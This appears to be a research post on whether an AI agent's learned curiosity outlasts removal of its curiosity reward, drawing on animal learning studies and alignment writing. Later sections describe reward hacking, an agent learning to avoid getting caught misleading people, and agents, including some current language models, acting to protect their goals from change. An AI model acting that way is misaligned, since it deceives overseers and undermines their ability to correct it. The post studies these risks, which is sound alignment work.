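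Novelty may be a strong secondary reward because it is followed by many different rewards. B. F. Skinner proposed that a cue such as money, which is followed by several kinds of primary reward, becomes more valuable than a cue followed by only one kind. According to Rigoli, experiments have given this idea modest support at best. Ordinary value learning adds up the contributions of different rewards, so several weak rewards could together keep novelty attractive even if none of them would alone.

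### Allport's motives without a source

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, objected to theories that traced every adult interest to a few instincts. He accepted that motives begin this way but argued that they later sustain themselves. A student may choose a subject to please his parents and end up absorbed in it for life, so that "what was a means to an end has become an end in itself." A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living and still long for it after he has become a wealthy banker.

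He also offered evidence from experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a habit for food while hungry often still performed it when full. Rats trained on a long path kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. In another experiment, researchers treated rats' ears with an irritant. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making many extra cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no irritation.

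In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, which Rigoli describes, rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry pressed just as much when full, as long as no food came. Once pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had eaten this food only while hungry, so they had not yet learned that it was worth less when they were full. Allport's well-fed rats may also have had no experience of eating their food while full. His other rats kept up a useless ear-cleaning habit for some weeks, and he acknowledged that the study did not show whether the habit was permanent.

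Rigoli's human examples have a different weakness, since nobody took away all the other rewards. The banker may remember the sea as beautiful, and the student may enjoy solving problems and being good at something. Rigoli also notes that people acquire most of their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them. This might mean that early secondary rewards resist change, which would matter for a curiosity reward that is switched on only in youth. But adults usually live among people who approve of their values, so the approval that first rewarded those values may never have stopped.

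Behaviourists of Allport's day preferred to explain such motives by conditioning. In one of their examples, fine June weather makes a man in the city want to go fishing because his earlier trips were in such weather. Allport replied that this made interests depend on chance stimuli and didn't explain why people overcome obstacles to pursue them. In 1942, David McClelland treated functional autonomy as a case of extinction, so such motives may be dying out too slowly for anyone to notice. The loop in the table would behave this way.

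William McDougall, who did trace motives to instincts, had already raised another objection. He argued that if practice turned a skill into a motive, perfectly practised skills such as walking should have become the strongest motives. Allport answered that only unfinished skills and interests drive people. A learner driver badly wants to master the car, but an experienced one just uses it to get somewhere. Science and art can keep motivating people because they are never finished.

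By this reasoning, novelty-seeking is a good candidate for an autonomous motive, because an agent never runs out of new things. But that doesn't explain why new things would stay rewarding. Once the curiosity reward is removed, a temporal-difference agent could learn from each new thing that novelty brings no reward.

### Cats that had mated before castration

Castration removes the main source of testosterone, on which male sexual behaviour normally depends. In 1958, Jay Rosenblatt and Lester Aronson reported that sexually experienced male cats kept mating after castration for much longer than inexperienced males, some for many months. Earlier learning had evidently helped the behaviour persist after the loss of hormonal support.

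It's doubtful that the motive had become independent of the reward. Testosterone affects how strongly an animal responds to a female and whether it can mate at all, but it is not itself the reward for mating. An experienced cat that still managed to mate could get pleasure from it, so the reward may have shrunk without stopping. This is closer to reducing an agent's curiosity reward than to removing it. The behaviour also generally declined in the end.

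Experience is not always necessary either. Castrated male rodents usually lose the ejaculatory reflex within three weeks, but some Siberian hamsters still mate six months later. *Post-castration retention of reproductive behavior*, by Costantini, Park and colleagues, found that mating before the operation significantly raised the share of males that kept mating, but 25 per cent kept mating without that experience. Those hamsters had no learned value of mating to preserve, so something in their biology must have supported the behaviour without testosterone from the testes. It may have helped the experienced hamsters too.

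Whether sexual behaviour persists after an operation depends greatly on what the operation removes. *The role of gonadal hormones* reports that removing the ovaries of female dogs and cats usually ends their sexual behaviour completely and at once. If learning alone could keep a motive alive, we would expect more of these females to continue for a while.

### Learning to like effort

Effort is a better comparison for novelty, because it too is a feature of many situations. Animals usually choose the easier of two ways to the same reward. Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, proposed that rewarding hard work makes the feeling of effort a secondary reward, so that effort becomes less unpleasant in other tasks too.

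Wenrich and colleagues gave some rats food each time they ran down an alley and others only after every 15th run. They then taught both groups to press a lever, with food for each press, and later stopped the food. The rats that had run 15 times per reward kept pressing longer, although both groups had learned to press under the same conditions.

The rats might have just learned to put up with missing rewards. Eisenberger and colleagues addressed this by varying how hard rats had to press a lever. When a rat in the hard group pressed too weakly to earn food, the researchers required an extra press from its partner in the easy group, so both made the same number of presses per reward. The hard group later ran more in an alley after its food stopped, which is good evidence that something about effort carried over from the lever to the alley.

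Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tested whether people would seek out effort when they expected no further reward. In the laboratory, 121 people did memory tasks for small sums of money. For one group, the sum depended on how hard they were working, which the researchers inferred from their heart activity. The other group received random sums. Everyone then chose maths problems at one of five levels of difficulty, knowing they would get no money or feedback.

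The people rewarded for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the others. The difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how good people thought they were at maths. It did not detectably shrink as people made more choices. In five later online experiments, with 1,457 people in total, the reward depended on the difficulty of the memory task. Two of these experiments, including the largest (500 people), found a significant difference, as did the combined analysis.

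The effect seems real but small, and no one tested the participants again after a week or a month. The liking for effort survived the end of the payments for part of one session, which doesn't show that it had become independent of them. Eisenberger's theory doesn't predict independence either, since he expects rewards for easy work to extinguish some of the value of effort. He also expects the liking for effort to spread further when a wider variety of tasks is rewarded. A curiosity reward covers almost every kind of situation, so if novelty works the same way, its value should spread unusually far.

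Removing a reward can also leave less motivation than there was before the reward was introduced. Clay and colleagues tested people on a different task partly because payment can make people less willing to continue the same activity once the payment ends. Researchers disagree about how general this effect is, and Bardach and Murayama review findings on both sides in *The role of rewards in motivation*. The simple value rule cannot produce such a drop, because it lets a value fall only to p·r.

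### When knowledge makes more knowledge rewarding

Murayama (2022), in *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition*, explains how curiosity could sustain itself for years. Someone notices a gap in what they know, looks for the answer and finds it rewarding. The reward raises the value they expect from further information, and the new knowledge reveals further gaps. Murayama calls this a self-boosting effect. For example, a student who learns to solve quadratic equations may start to wonder about cubic ones, whereas eating doesn't usually make someone hungrier.

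The evidence is stronger for single steps than for the whole cycle. Jepma's experiment with pictures suggests that closing a gap is rewarding. In a 2016 study of trivia questions, Marvin and Shohamy found that people remembered answers better when the answers satisfied them more than they had expected, which fits the idea that a prediction error drives the learning. Other studies find that people who know more about a subject tend to be more interested in it, but the interest may have come first.

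None of these studies removed the reward for knowledge, and in Murayama's account each new piece of knowledge brings another reward. Such a motive can grow for decades while still depending on that reward. If a designer deleted the reward from an agent, and neither approval nor task success followed its discoveries, the values of finding an answer and noticing the next question would support only each other and would decline slowly towards zero. An expert agent would notice more gaps in its knowledge than a beginner, so it would have more chances to act on its remaining curiosity and would learn sooner that answers no longer brought a reward.

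## Novelty-seeking that survives because it is useful

An expert agent's discoveries are usually useful, as when the parcel robot finds a mislaid parcel in a new room. A more capable robot could work out beforehand whether a particular room is worth exploring. After the curiosity reward was removed, it would then keep seeking novelty only where doing so was useful.

### Curiosity as a drive and as a way of working

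Byrnes's proposal to switch curiosity off depends on his expectation that a competent agent will seek surprises as a learned rule of thumb. When a reader doubted that an agent could manage without the drive, Byrnes answered that a chess program needs no built-in urge to protect its queen. It can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad, and AlphaZero plays very well without such an urge. He also notes that curiosity can get in the way of useful inquiry. For example, people sometimes read an extremely boring book because they need what is in it, although anything else would interest them more.

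In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, separates three meanings of curiosity: something people enjoy and care about for its own sake, the drive that evolution gave our ancestors, and a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and staying with it until it makes sense. Soares thinks an effective AI will probably need the behaviours but suspects that it won't care about curiosity for itself. He makes the same point about survival, arguing that an AI sent to fetch coffee can avoid walking in front of trucks without fearing death, because it couldn't fetch the coffee after being hit.

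One commenter objected that a superintelligence could use planning to behave curiously, but it would first have to become that capable, and a curiosity reward is a very effective way to make it so. Byrnes would agree, which is why he wants the curiosity drive at the start.

Gwern doubts that even an agent just starting to learn needs a curiosity reward. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he argues that curiosity emerges from ordinary training when it helps an agent earn reward. For this to happen, the environment must contain things the agent cannot already predict, but not so many that learning is pointless. The agent must also be able to remember and use what it learns, and live long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of learning. He suggests that robots that pool their experience might not need individual curiosity, because the fleet could explore a great deal without any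 one robot looking curious. Each robot could act on one guess about the world until it succeeded or failed, and the shared model would learn from the result.

### What an untried option is worth

The condition about living long enough can be made exact. Suppose the parcel robot earns 5 for each delivery by the usual lift and has never tried the service tunnel. With probability 0.3 the tunnel goes through, and every delivery that way earns 10. Otherwise it is a dead end and earns 0. After one trip, the robot knows permanently whether the tunnel goes through.

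If the robot has n deliveries left and always takes the lift, it earns 5n. If it tries the tunnel first and then keeps to the better route, it earns on average

0.3 × 10n + 0.7 × 5(n − 1) = 6.5n − 3.5.

| Deliveries left | Lift every time | Tunnel first, then the better route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 61.5 |

The tunnel is worth trying with three deliveries left but not with two. The first trip earns only 3 on average, less than the lift, so the only reason to make it is to benefit later deliveries. A robot with no liking for tunnels would therefore explore in its first week and stop before its last, and an observer might well mistake this for curiosity that had worn off.

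Discounting has a similar effect. A robot with endless deliveries ahead should try the tunnel only if its discount factor γ per delivery is above 4/7 (about 0.57). Sharing results across a fleet has the opposite effect. If a hundred robots have one delivery each, the first can test the tunnel and report back. Together they then earn 646.5 on average instead of 500, although the robot that runs the test loses 2 on average.

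### Agents that learn when to explore

A simple value-learning agent that stores one number for unfamiliar doors cannot follow this reasoning, because the right choice depends on what it already knows and how much time it has left. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that training can produce the right pattern of choices without anyone writing a novelty bonus.

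Researchers trained a neural network to produce rewards for other agents. In each simulated lifetime, a new agent started with a random policy and learned a small grid-world task from the network's rewards alone, not from the task reward. The researchers adjusted the network to increase the total task reward that agents collected over their lifetimes. The network received the agent's full history so far as input, but the researchers did not build in any reward for novelty.

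In the Empty Rooms task, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for all 200 episodes of a lifetime and moved for the next agent. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward only returning to it. Two hand-written bonuses, one for rarely visited places and one for prediction errors, kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal, so the agent was slower to settle on the best route.

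Another task had three objects with hidden rewards that stayed fixed for an agent's lifetime. Object A's reward was between −1 and 1, B's between −0.5 and 0, and C's between 0 and 0.5. The network encouraged agents to visit A and C in the first episodes, then to return to whichever had given more reward, and it discouraged visits to B throughout. A bonus for reducing uncertainty would have favoured both B and C, since their rewards were equally uncertain. But B's reward can never be higher than C's, so learning it would not help an agent choose.

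In a third task, the rewards of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The network learned to penalise the agent's current favourite a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent's choices more varied just as variety was about to become useful.

Zheng and colleagues also trained the network to maximise reward within each episode instead of over a lifetime. It did worse on both tasks with uncertain objects, because trying A can lead to a loss that is made up only in later episodes, and rewards from those episodes no longer counted.

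These agents received a learned curiosity reward, so the experiments don't show what an agent does after losing it. They do show that task success alone can shape a novelty reward that stops when novelty is no longer useful. The experiments used small, hand-built worlds, and the researchers present them as proofs of concept.

Meta-reinforcement learning doesn't use a separate reward. In RL², a network with a memory trains on many lifetimes of related tasks and learns from the task reward alone. Its weights can stay fixed on a new task, because whether it explores depends on its memory of what has happened so far. RL² outperformed the agents with learned rewards, which had to start each lifetime from a random policy. A parcel robot of this type would stop looking for shortcuts once it had found the best one, even if the manufacturer had frozen its weights.

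But such learning can be brittle. When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, the RL² agent did poorly on the three-object task, whereas new agents trained with the learned reward still learned what to look for. An agent that explores sensibly where it trained may therefore explore badly in other environments.

Language models have followed a similar course. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues had models choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and found that most settled on one option too early. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with a prompt that summarised past results and asked it to reason step by step. In 2025, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text games such as Twenty Questions and Mastermind, where a player wins by gathering information. Their training favoured successful play and gave no bonus for novelty. The model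 also improved on types of game it had not trained on. Later that year, Yulun Jiang and colleagues trained agents over several attempts at the same task, so that what an agent learned in a failed attempt could help it in the next. These agents did better at Sokoban and Minesweeper than agents trained on single attempts.

Task reward alone is not always enough. In the 2026 ScienceWorld paint-mixing test, learning levelled off at a lower score without a bonus. But that result concerns getting an agent started, while work on meta-learning suggests that an agent with enough varied practice can decide when to explore.

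### What further training does to a useful trait

If the robot keeps training after the curiosity reward is removed, its novelty-seeking may even increase. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how a trait spreads when the reward function doesn't include it. In its simplest simulation, the reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action, and some actions also have a trait that correlates with quality, either positively or negatively. The reward function was the same in both cases, but as training continued, the trait became more common where the correlation was positive and rarer where it was negative.

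The paper tracks this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the simplest case, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to its covariance with reward. If the robot takes an unfamiliar route on a share p of its trips, and unfamiliar routes earn d more than familiar ones on average, the covariance is p(1 − p)d. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.3, the covariance is 0.075, so novelty-seeking increases. If unfamiliar routes earn 0.1 less, the covariance is −0.025 and novelty-seeking declines. A robot that already takes unfamiliar routes on 95 per cent of its trips would change about a fifth as fast as one that takes them on 50 per cent, because it seldom takes familiar routes for the training to reinforce.

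The variety of training also matters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, mathematically models the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. *Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction from a toy model, in which a general strategy that starts out very rare can still dominate if training is diverse enough.

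Suppose the parcel robot makes 10,000 training trips spread over 100 buildings. A trick that works in one building, such as taking the east stairs, gets reinforced on about 100 of them. Looking over a new building before starting work can be reinforced on all 10,000. The general strategy in *Physics of RL* is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well, while Apollo Research is concerned with misaligned traits more broadly. But the argument should apply to any strategy that helps nearly everywhere, including curiosity. A general-purpose AGI would have very varied training, so it is the type of agent most likely to keep investigating after its curiosity reward is removed.

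### Tests that separate a means from an end

As long as information is useful, a robot that likes novelty and a robot that explores only to earn more later behave much alike. A designer can distinguish them by shortening the horizon. On the last delivery, the tunnel earns 3 on average and the lift earns 5, so the second robot takes the lift.

A robot that takes the lift on the last delivery may still like novelty. Suppose it values finding something out at 1, whatever it learns. The tunnel is then worth 4 to it, which is still less than the 5 it gets from the lift. With two deliveries left, the same robot tries the tunnel, because it values that at 10.5 and always taking the lift at 10. A better test is to vary the lift's pay on the last delivery. A robot that doesn't like novelty takes the lift when it pays more than 3, while this robot takes it only when it pays more than 4.

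The designer can also offer, before the robot sets out, to sell it the answer to whether the tunnel goes through. The table gives the most each robot should pay, assuming that being told satisfies the liking as much as going to look does.

| Deliveries left | Robot that explores only as a means | Robot that also values finding out at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
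| 0 | 0 | 1 |

With three deliveries left, both robots would pay the same, because the second would otherwise explore the tunnel itself and satisfy its liking that way. The difference appears only as the deliveries run out. A designer who tested the robots only early in their working lives could therefore miss the second robot's liking.

The bottom row is the best test because it doesn't depend on what the robot believes about the tunnel. A robot with no liking for novelty would also hold out for 4 on its last delivery if it thought the tunnel had a 40 per cent chance of going through. Once no deliveries remain, no belief about the tunnel could justify giving anything up to learn whether it goes through.

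The robot itself must expect the information to be useless. A robot that belongs to a fleet may look into the tunnel for the others, or because it expects another job in the building or praise from the owner for finding out. For a general-purpose agent, almost any fact might be useful one day, so giving up a little to learn one is weak evidence that it seeks novelty for its own sake. The evidence is much stronger if the robot gives up just as much however few choices it has left to make. To rule out restlessness, the designer can offer an equally easy look at something the robot already knows. A robot that takes an unpractised route to the useless information, such as asking the caretaker for a key, is probably not acting from habit.

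In 2014, Robert Wilson and colleagues had volunteers choose between two slot machines after seeing a few results from each, sometimes more from one than the other. The volunteers then had either one choice left or six. When they had six, they more often picked the machine they knew less about, as they should if they wanted the information for later choices. This is evidence that people explore partly because the information will be useful, but it doesn't rule out that they also like information for its own sake and seek it even when they have only one choice left.

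### Paying for information that cannot help

Several studies have offered information that could not affect the outcome. In 2016, Daniel Bennett and colleagues let 80 people in two experiments pay to learn the result of a lottery early. People gave up a considerable part of their winnings to find out, even though knowing could not change the result. The researchers attributed this to a dislike of waiting in uncertainty. If they are right, people were paying for relief from uncertainty and might have cared little about the information itself.

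Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009) let two monkeys choose between two targets. One led to a symbol showing whether a large or small drink of water was coming, and the other led to a meaningless symbol. The choice did not affect the size of the drink, but the monkeys came to prefer the informative target. The dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of water responded in the same way to the prospect of information. In a later experiment by Tommy Blanchard and colleagues, monkeys gave up some water to see the informative symbol.

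Pigeons give up more reward. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall (2010) gave them a choice between two options. One produced food 20 per cent of the time, and a coloured signal showed straight away whether it was coming. The other produced food 50 per cent of the time, but its signals did not show whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred the first option and so gave up three-fifths of the food available. They may have chosen it because they liked seeing the signal for food, rather than because they wanted the information. Food always followed that signal, which would make it a strong secondary reward.

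Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015) found a similar preference in starlings. The birds gave up food for information that came just after their choice, but not for information that came just before the outcome. The researchers proposed that this preference is useful in the wild, where a bird that learns early that its prey has escaped can abandon the chase and look for something else. They calculated that the starlings' preferences would have earned the most food if the birds could have acted on what they learned, but in the experiment the birds had to wait regardless.

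On this account, evolution favoured a taste for early information because it was usually useful, and the birds keep that taste even where it is useless. Soares's distinction between the drive and the behaviour therefore applies to them too. One difference from the parcel robot is that the starlings' taste may be a primary reward that was still in force during the experiment, in which case no reward had been removed. The studies show that animals can value information for its own sake, even when this leaves them worse off, but they don't show that such a value outlasts the reward that created it.

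### How a useful rule might come to be liked

A means could also turn into an end through learning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes how this might happen in AI training. It compares a model that tries to do well by the standards of its training as a means to a long-term goal with one that wants to do well for its own sake. The first model needs an extra reasoning step to check that doing well still serves its goal. If that check never changes what the model does during training, nothing reinforces it, so it may gradually disappear and leave a model of the second type.

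An agent that seeks novelty as a means needs a similar check on whether the information is likely to help. In Zheng and colleagues' tasks, an agent that kept exploring lost reward, so the check mattered and training could preserve it. Where new information nearly always helps, the check would matter little, and an agent that simply liked novelty would get almost as much reward. Designers could guard against such a liking by including plenty of training tasks in which investigating wastes time. This account is an inference from a hypothesis about other motives.

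Byrnes once made the related suggestion that the brain's algorithms don't deeply distinguish between wanting something for itself and wanting it for what it leads to. A plan the brain rates highly would go through the same computation in both cases. He deleted the passage in January 2026, saying that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant.

But his account of how an agent assigns credit raises much the same worry. He thinks that, to a first approximation, credit goes to whatever the agent is thinking about when a reward arrives. The first idea that predicts the reward well also tends to keep the credit, since it leaves no prediction error for a better idea to explain. A young robot can't yet tell which new rooms will be useful, so if nearly all of them help with its work, the idea "unfamiliar" gets the credit.

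Suppose the task reward has given "unfamiliar" a weight of 1 in this way. The robot then learns to recognise useful rooms, and begins to meet new rooms that alternate between useless (worth 0) and useful (worth 1). With the adding-up rule from the east wing example and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on "unfamiliar" is still 0.34 after 20 of each, compared with 0.12 after 20 useless rooms alone. Each useful room restores some of the weight that the useless ones removed, so the robot is still drawn to new rooms it can see are useless. This attraction fades slowly, and the weight is down to 0.15 after 40 of each.

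Byrnes also describes a design that could help, in which the value function has a separate part for each drive. Programmers could then see how much of a plan's appeal came from curiosity, even if the curiosity reward lay many steps away. They could also set the weight on that part to zero, and the learned value of curiosity would immediately stop affecting the agent's decisions, much as in the agents with two tables. This would not change the 0.34, because it was learned from the task reward.

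## When the learned value of novelty is never corrected

In that example, the weight on "unfamiliar" shrank because the robot kept entering new rooms, kept learning and registered that some of them gave no reward. A temporal-difference agent's learned values don't fade with time alone. The weight can stay as it was when the curiosity reward ended if the designers stop the learning or the robot's work offers nothing new. The same could happen if the robot's expectations supplied the missing reward, or if the robot interfered with its training.

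### Pausing the updates to an agent's desires

Designers might stop the learning for a reason unrelated to curiosity, such as preventing reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way they never intended. Reward hacking is Byrnes's main concern in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. For example, if people's approval is part of the reward function, an AGI could get it by kidnapping their families. He thinks this is hard to prevent because learning keeps bringing the agent's desires closer to what the reward function actually rewards, including anything the designers rewarded by mistake.

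An obvious remedy is to pause updates to the agent's desires before it learns to like the loopholes. The agent would still have to learn facts about the world, but Byrnes thinks it could remain very capable, because a planner can work out how to get what it already wants. The updates matter mostly for practised routines.

The same pause would preserve whatever curiosity the agent had learned by then, as freezing all learning did in the grid-world experiments. But a parcel robot whose desires had stopped changing would still improve its map, and so get better at finding new rooms.

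Byrnes treats goal misgeneralization and reward hacking as opposite ways for motives to go wrong. In goal misgeneralization, desires stay the same when they should change, whereas in reward hacking, a flawed reward function updates them. Leftover curiosity is a form of goal misgeneralization, so pausing learning to avoid reward hacking makes leftover curiosity more likely.

The designers could delete the curiosity reward first, let the robot open unrewarding doors for a while, and then pause its desires. But with a learning rate of 0.01, the robot would need to open about 230 doors to bring the value of novelty down to a tenth of its starting level. It would still be learning from all its other rewards during that time, so it could learn loopholes.

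Pausing early is no better. Early stopping helps in ordinary machine learning when a model learns the real pattern before the noise, but Byrnes doubts that agents learn desires in a similar order. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed only when they notice. His proposal also requires curiosity from the start, so an early pause could come when curiosity is near its strongest.

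For these reasons Byrnes prefers selective limits to a blanket pause. His *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) describes one version. Programmers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent, edit its value directly so that the agent strongly desires it, and then keep that desire from fading or facing competing desires. They could use the same tools to lower the value of "unfamiliar" without waiting for the robot to open any doors. But they would have to find every concept through which the agent values novelty, and an experienced agent might have separate ones for puzzles, surprises and unexplored places. Byrnes has also become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023, partly because an agent's concepts shift as it learns more.

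### Why avoidance lasts and novelty-seeking usually shouldn't

Even an agent that learns normally can keep an outdated value if it never meets the evidence against it. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne demonstrated this in a classic 1953 experiment, in which they taught dogs to jump over a barrier at a warning signal to avoid a shock. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) report in *Avoidance learning* that the dogs still jumped at the signal long after the researchers had turned the shock off for good. Melzack (1954) reports in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* that the jumping continued unchanged through all 200 test trials, and that most of the dogs kept jumping long after they had stopped showing bodily signs of fear.

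A dog that jumps as soon as the signal starts can't find out that the shock is no longer coming. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a temporal-difference model that divides the time between signal and shock into moments, each with its own learned value. An animal that jumps at the first moment never reaches the later ones, so they keep their threat. The first moment loses much of its threat because it now leads to safety, which would explain why the dogs could jump so calmly.

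The model also predicts that avoidance eventually ends. In an experiment that Moutoussis and colleagues describe, rodents first received shocks about ten seconds after a light, with no way to escape. The researchers then gave them a way over a barrier and switched off the shocks at the same time. For about 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner. Then the jumping slowly declined, and after 270 trials they stayed past the moment when the shock used to arrive. In the model, the jumping declines because an animal sometimes jumps a little late. The later moment turns out to be harmless and loses some of its threat, so the animal jumps late more often.

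Blocking the escape route speeds this up. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder in a similar way, by having patients enter a feared situation and hold back from their usual protective behaviour. In the simulation, the blocked trials only had to weaken the fear until the animal sometimes stayed, and ordinary experience then removed the remaining fear.

Missing evidence does not always fully explain why a learned value persists. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* found that rats with a history of avoidance lost their fear much as control rats did once they met the signal without the shock, which suggests that avoiding had not damaged their ability to learn. However, they had trained for only two days. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats could avoid a shock at the end of a 30-second tone by stepping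 onto a platform, away from a bar that gave them sugar pellets. The researchers later blocked the platform and played the tone without shocks. Rats trained for 20 days learned less from this than rats trained for 8, and their avoidance persisted. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning* reports that rats of the Wistar-Kyoto strain avoided less by the end of each extinction session but avoided again on the first trial of the next.

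An agent that seeks new things keeps encountering evidence that they no longer bring reward, whereas an agent that avoids something misses the evidence that would correct it. For example, two robots might have equal and opposite mistakes. One values unfamiliar doors at 1, although they are now worth 0. The other values a staircase at −1 because of a loose step that someone has since repaired, so the staircase is also worth 0. Each robot can instead do something else worth 0. Both use the earlier rule for random choice with a temperature of 0.2, and both have a learning rate of 0.1.

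The first robot initially opens 99 per cent of the doors it passes. After passing about 24, it has opened 20, and the value it assigns to them has fallen to 0.12. The second robot initially takes the stairs about once in 150 opportunities, so it needs about 470 opportunities on average to climb them 20 times and correct its value by the same amount. The first robot's curiosity leads it to open the doors, so it corrects its own value without anyone having to stop it from avoiding them.

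The learned value of novelty is corrected only while the robot keeps opening doors. A greedy robot with something better to do stops opening them before that value reaches zero, as in the depot example. A robot that spends three years in a building it knows completely gets no correction, so its interest in new rooms could be as strong as ever when its owner moves it elsewhere.

Some kinds of novelty may also be out of reach until much later. Byrnes gives the example of his wish to visit Paris, where he has never been. The wish is already in his brain and may one day affect what he does, but it hasn't yet. An AGI could similarly have a strong liking for experiments it lacks the equipment or permission to run, and opening unrewarding doors might do little to weaken that liking. This worries me less for a parcel robot than for an agent that could one day build its own laboratories, because its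 leftover liking for novelty could do far more damage.

### Expectations that supply the missing reward

An agent can also encounter the evidence and fail to learn from it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described this in 2021 as a *trapped prior*. In his account, perception combines sensory evidence with what the person already expects. Someone with a severe phobia of dogs finds an hour with a calm Rottweiler terrifying, because the expectation of danger outweighs the signs that the dog is friendly, and then remembers it as another terrible experience with a dog. Therapists therefore start with something mild, such as photographs of dogs, where the evidence may outweigh the fear.

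Byrnes proposes a mechanism for this called *defer-to-predictor mode*. In his model, circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce built-in reactions such as bodily arousal, and a learned predictor is trained to anticipate them. The predictor can also trigger these reactions itself, which makes its prediction come true and leaves no error to learn from. If the idea of a spider causes strong arousal, the brain gets no signal that the arousal was a mistake, so the response may persist even after thousands of encounters with harmless spiders.

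A small addition to the learning rule shows how much depends on the blend. Suppose the reward the robot registers at a new room is wV + (1 − w)r, where V is the value it expected, r is the reward its code actually gives, and w is the weight on expectation. If nothing else of value follows, the prediction error is

wV + (1 − w)r − V = (1 − w)(r − V).

When r is 0, expectation slows the fading, multiplying its rate by 1 − w. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 1.

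| Weight on expectation (w) | Value after 20 unrewarded doors | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The learned value of novelty stays uncorrected permanently only if the agent relies completely on expectation. Anything less than complete reliance only delays the correction, although a long delay may look permanent.

Whether a thrill at novelty could work this way depends on where the reward comes from. Many artificial agents calculate the curiosity reward from a visit count or a prediction error, so their expectations cannot replace it, and w is 0. A brain-like agent might have a built-in state of excitement that is rewarding in itself. If a learned predictor could trigger that state at the sight of an unfamiliar door, the robot would be rewarded before it turned the handle, whatever was behind the door.

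The designers of such an agent could easily remove the wrong part. If they removed only the circuit that detects novelty, the predictor could still cause excitement, and the agent could still be rewarded for it. They would also have to remove the reward for excitement, after which the value of new rooms would fade as usual.

Byrnes's account of compassion points to a similar danger. He suggests that people have a learned model that recognises other people, and that it updates only when the senses detect an actual person, for instance through a face or a voice. At other times the model still responds but doesn't change, so someone can care about an absent friend without gradually learning that harming absent friends brings no penalty. A curiosity drive built this way would be very hard to remove by deleting its built-in detector, because the learned model would keep responding and never update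 again.

Gamblers may be a better comparison than people with phobias, since gamblers approach what they overvalue. Moutoussis and colleagues cite evidence that near misses, such as losses that look close to wins, encourage further gambling and activate some of the brain regions that respond to winning money. They suggest that anxious people similarly treat harmless events as near disasters. A curious agent that treated empty rooms as near discoveries could stay interested through a great many of them. This is speculation, as nobody seems to have tested it with novelty.

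Such traps are probably uncommon. Moutoussis and colleagues show that someone who reasons by the rules of probability must become more confident that a situation is safe each time they face it unharmed, provided they gave safety some chance at first. Suppose a person gives a dog a 10 per cent chance of being harmless, and thinks a dangerous dog would attack at half of all meetings. After one meeting without an attack, the chance that the dog is harmless rises to 18 per cent, and after five it rises to 78 per cent. To stay afraid, the person has to break the rules somewhere, for example by ignoring the possibility that the dog is harmless. The parcel robot would likewise need a particular design flaw to keep placing a high value on empty rooms.

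### An agent that protects its curiosity

A capable agent might keep its curiosity on purpose. The usual argument is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes to that goal. Byrnes gives the example of a man who badly wants to prevent nuclear war and is making progress on a long disarmament project. If someone offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, he will refuse, because he judges the offer by what he wants now and the project would suffer.

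Byrnes thinks this tendency is very strong but not certain. It applies mainly to desires about the distant future, and an agent may also have other desires that favour a change. People fear brainwashing, yet many are glad that their wishes have changed over the decades. He admits that a cynic could call this rationalization, since people have no choice about getting older. A reader of his *Plan for mediocre alignment* pointed out that people constantly fail to judge changes to themselves by their current values.

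Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has argued since 2022 that a trained agent does not pursue reward. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and the agent ends up wanting the things those thoughts were about. On this view, the parcel robot wants to see new rooms, not to receive the number its code used to add when it saw one. Learning that the number has been deleted therefore gives the robot no reason to stop exploring. It might even give the robot a reason to protect its interest in new rooms, if it understands that this interest will now fade. An agent that wanted reward itself would lose interest in new rooms as soon as it believed the news. Experiments with current language models have found signs of both patterns, with some models acting to keep their existing preferences and others trying to please whatever grades them.

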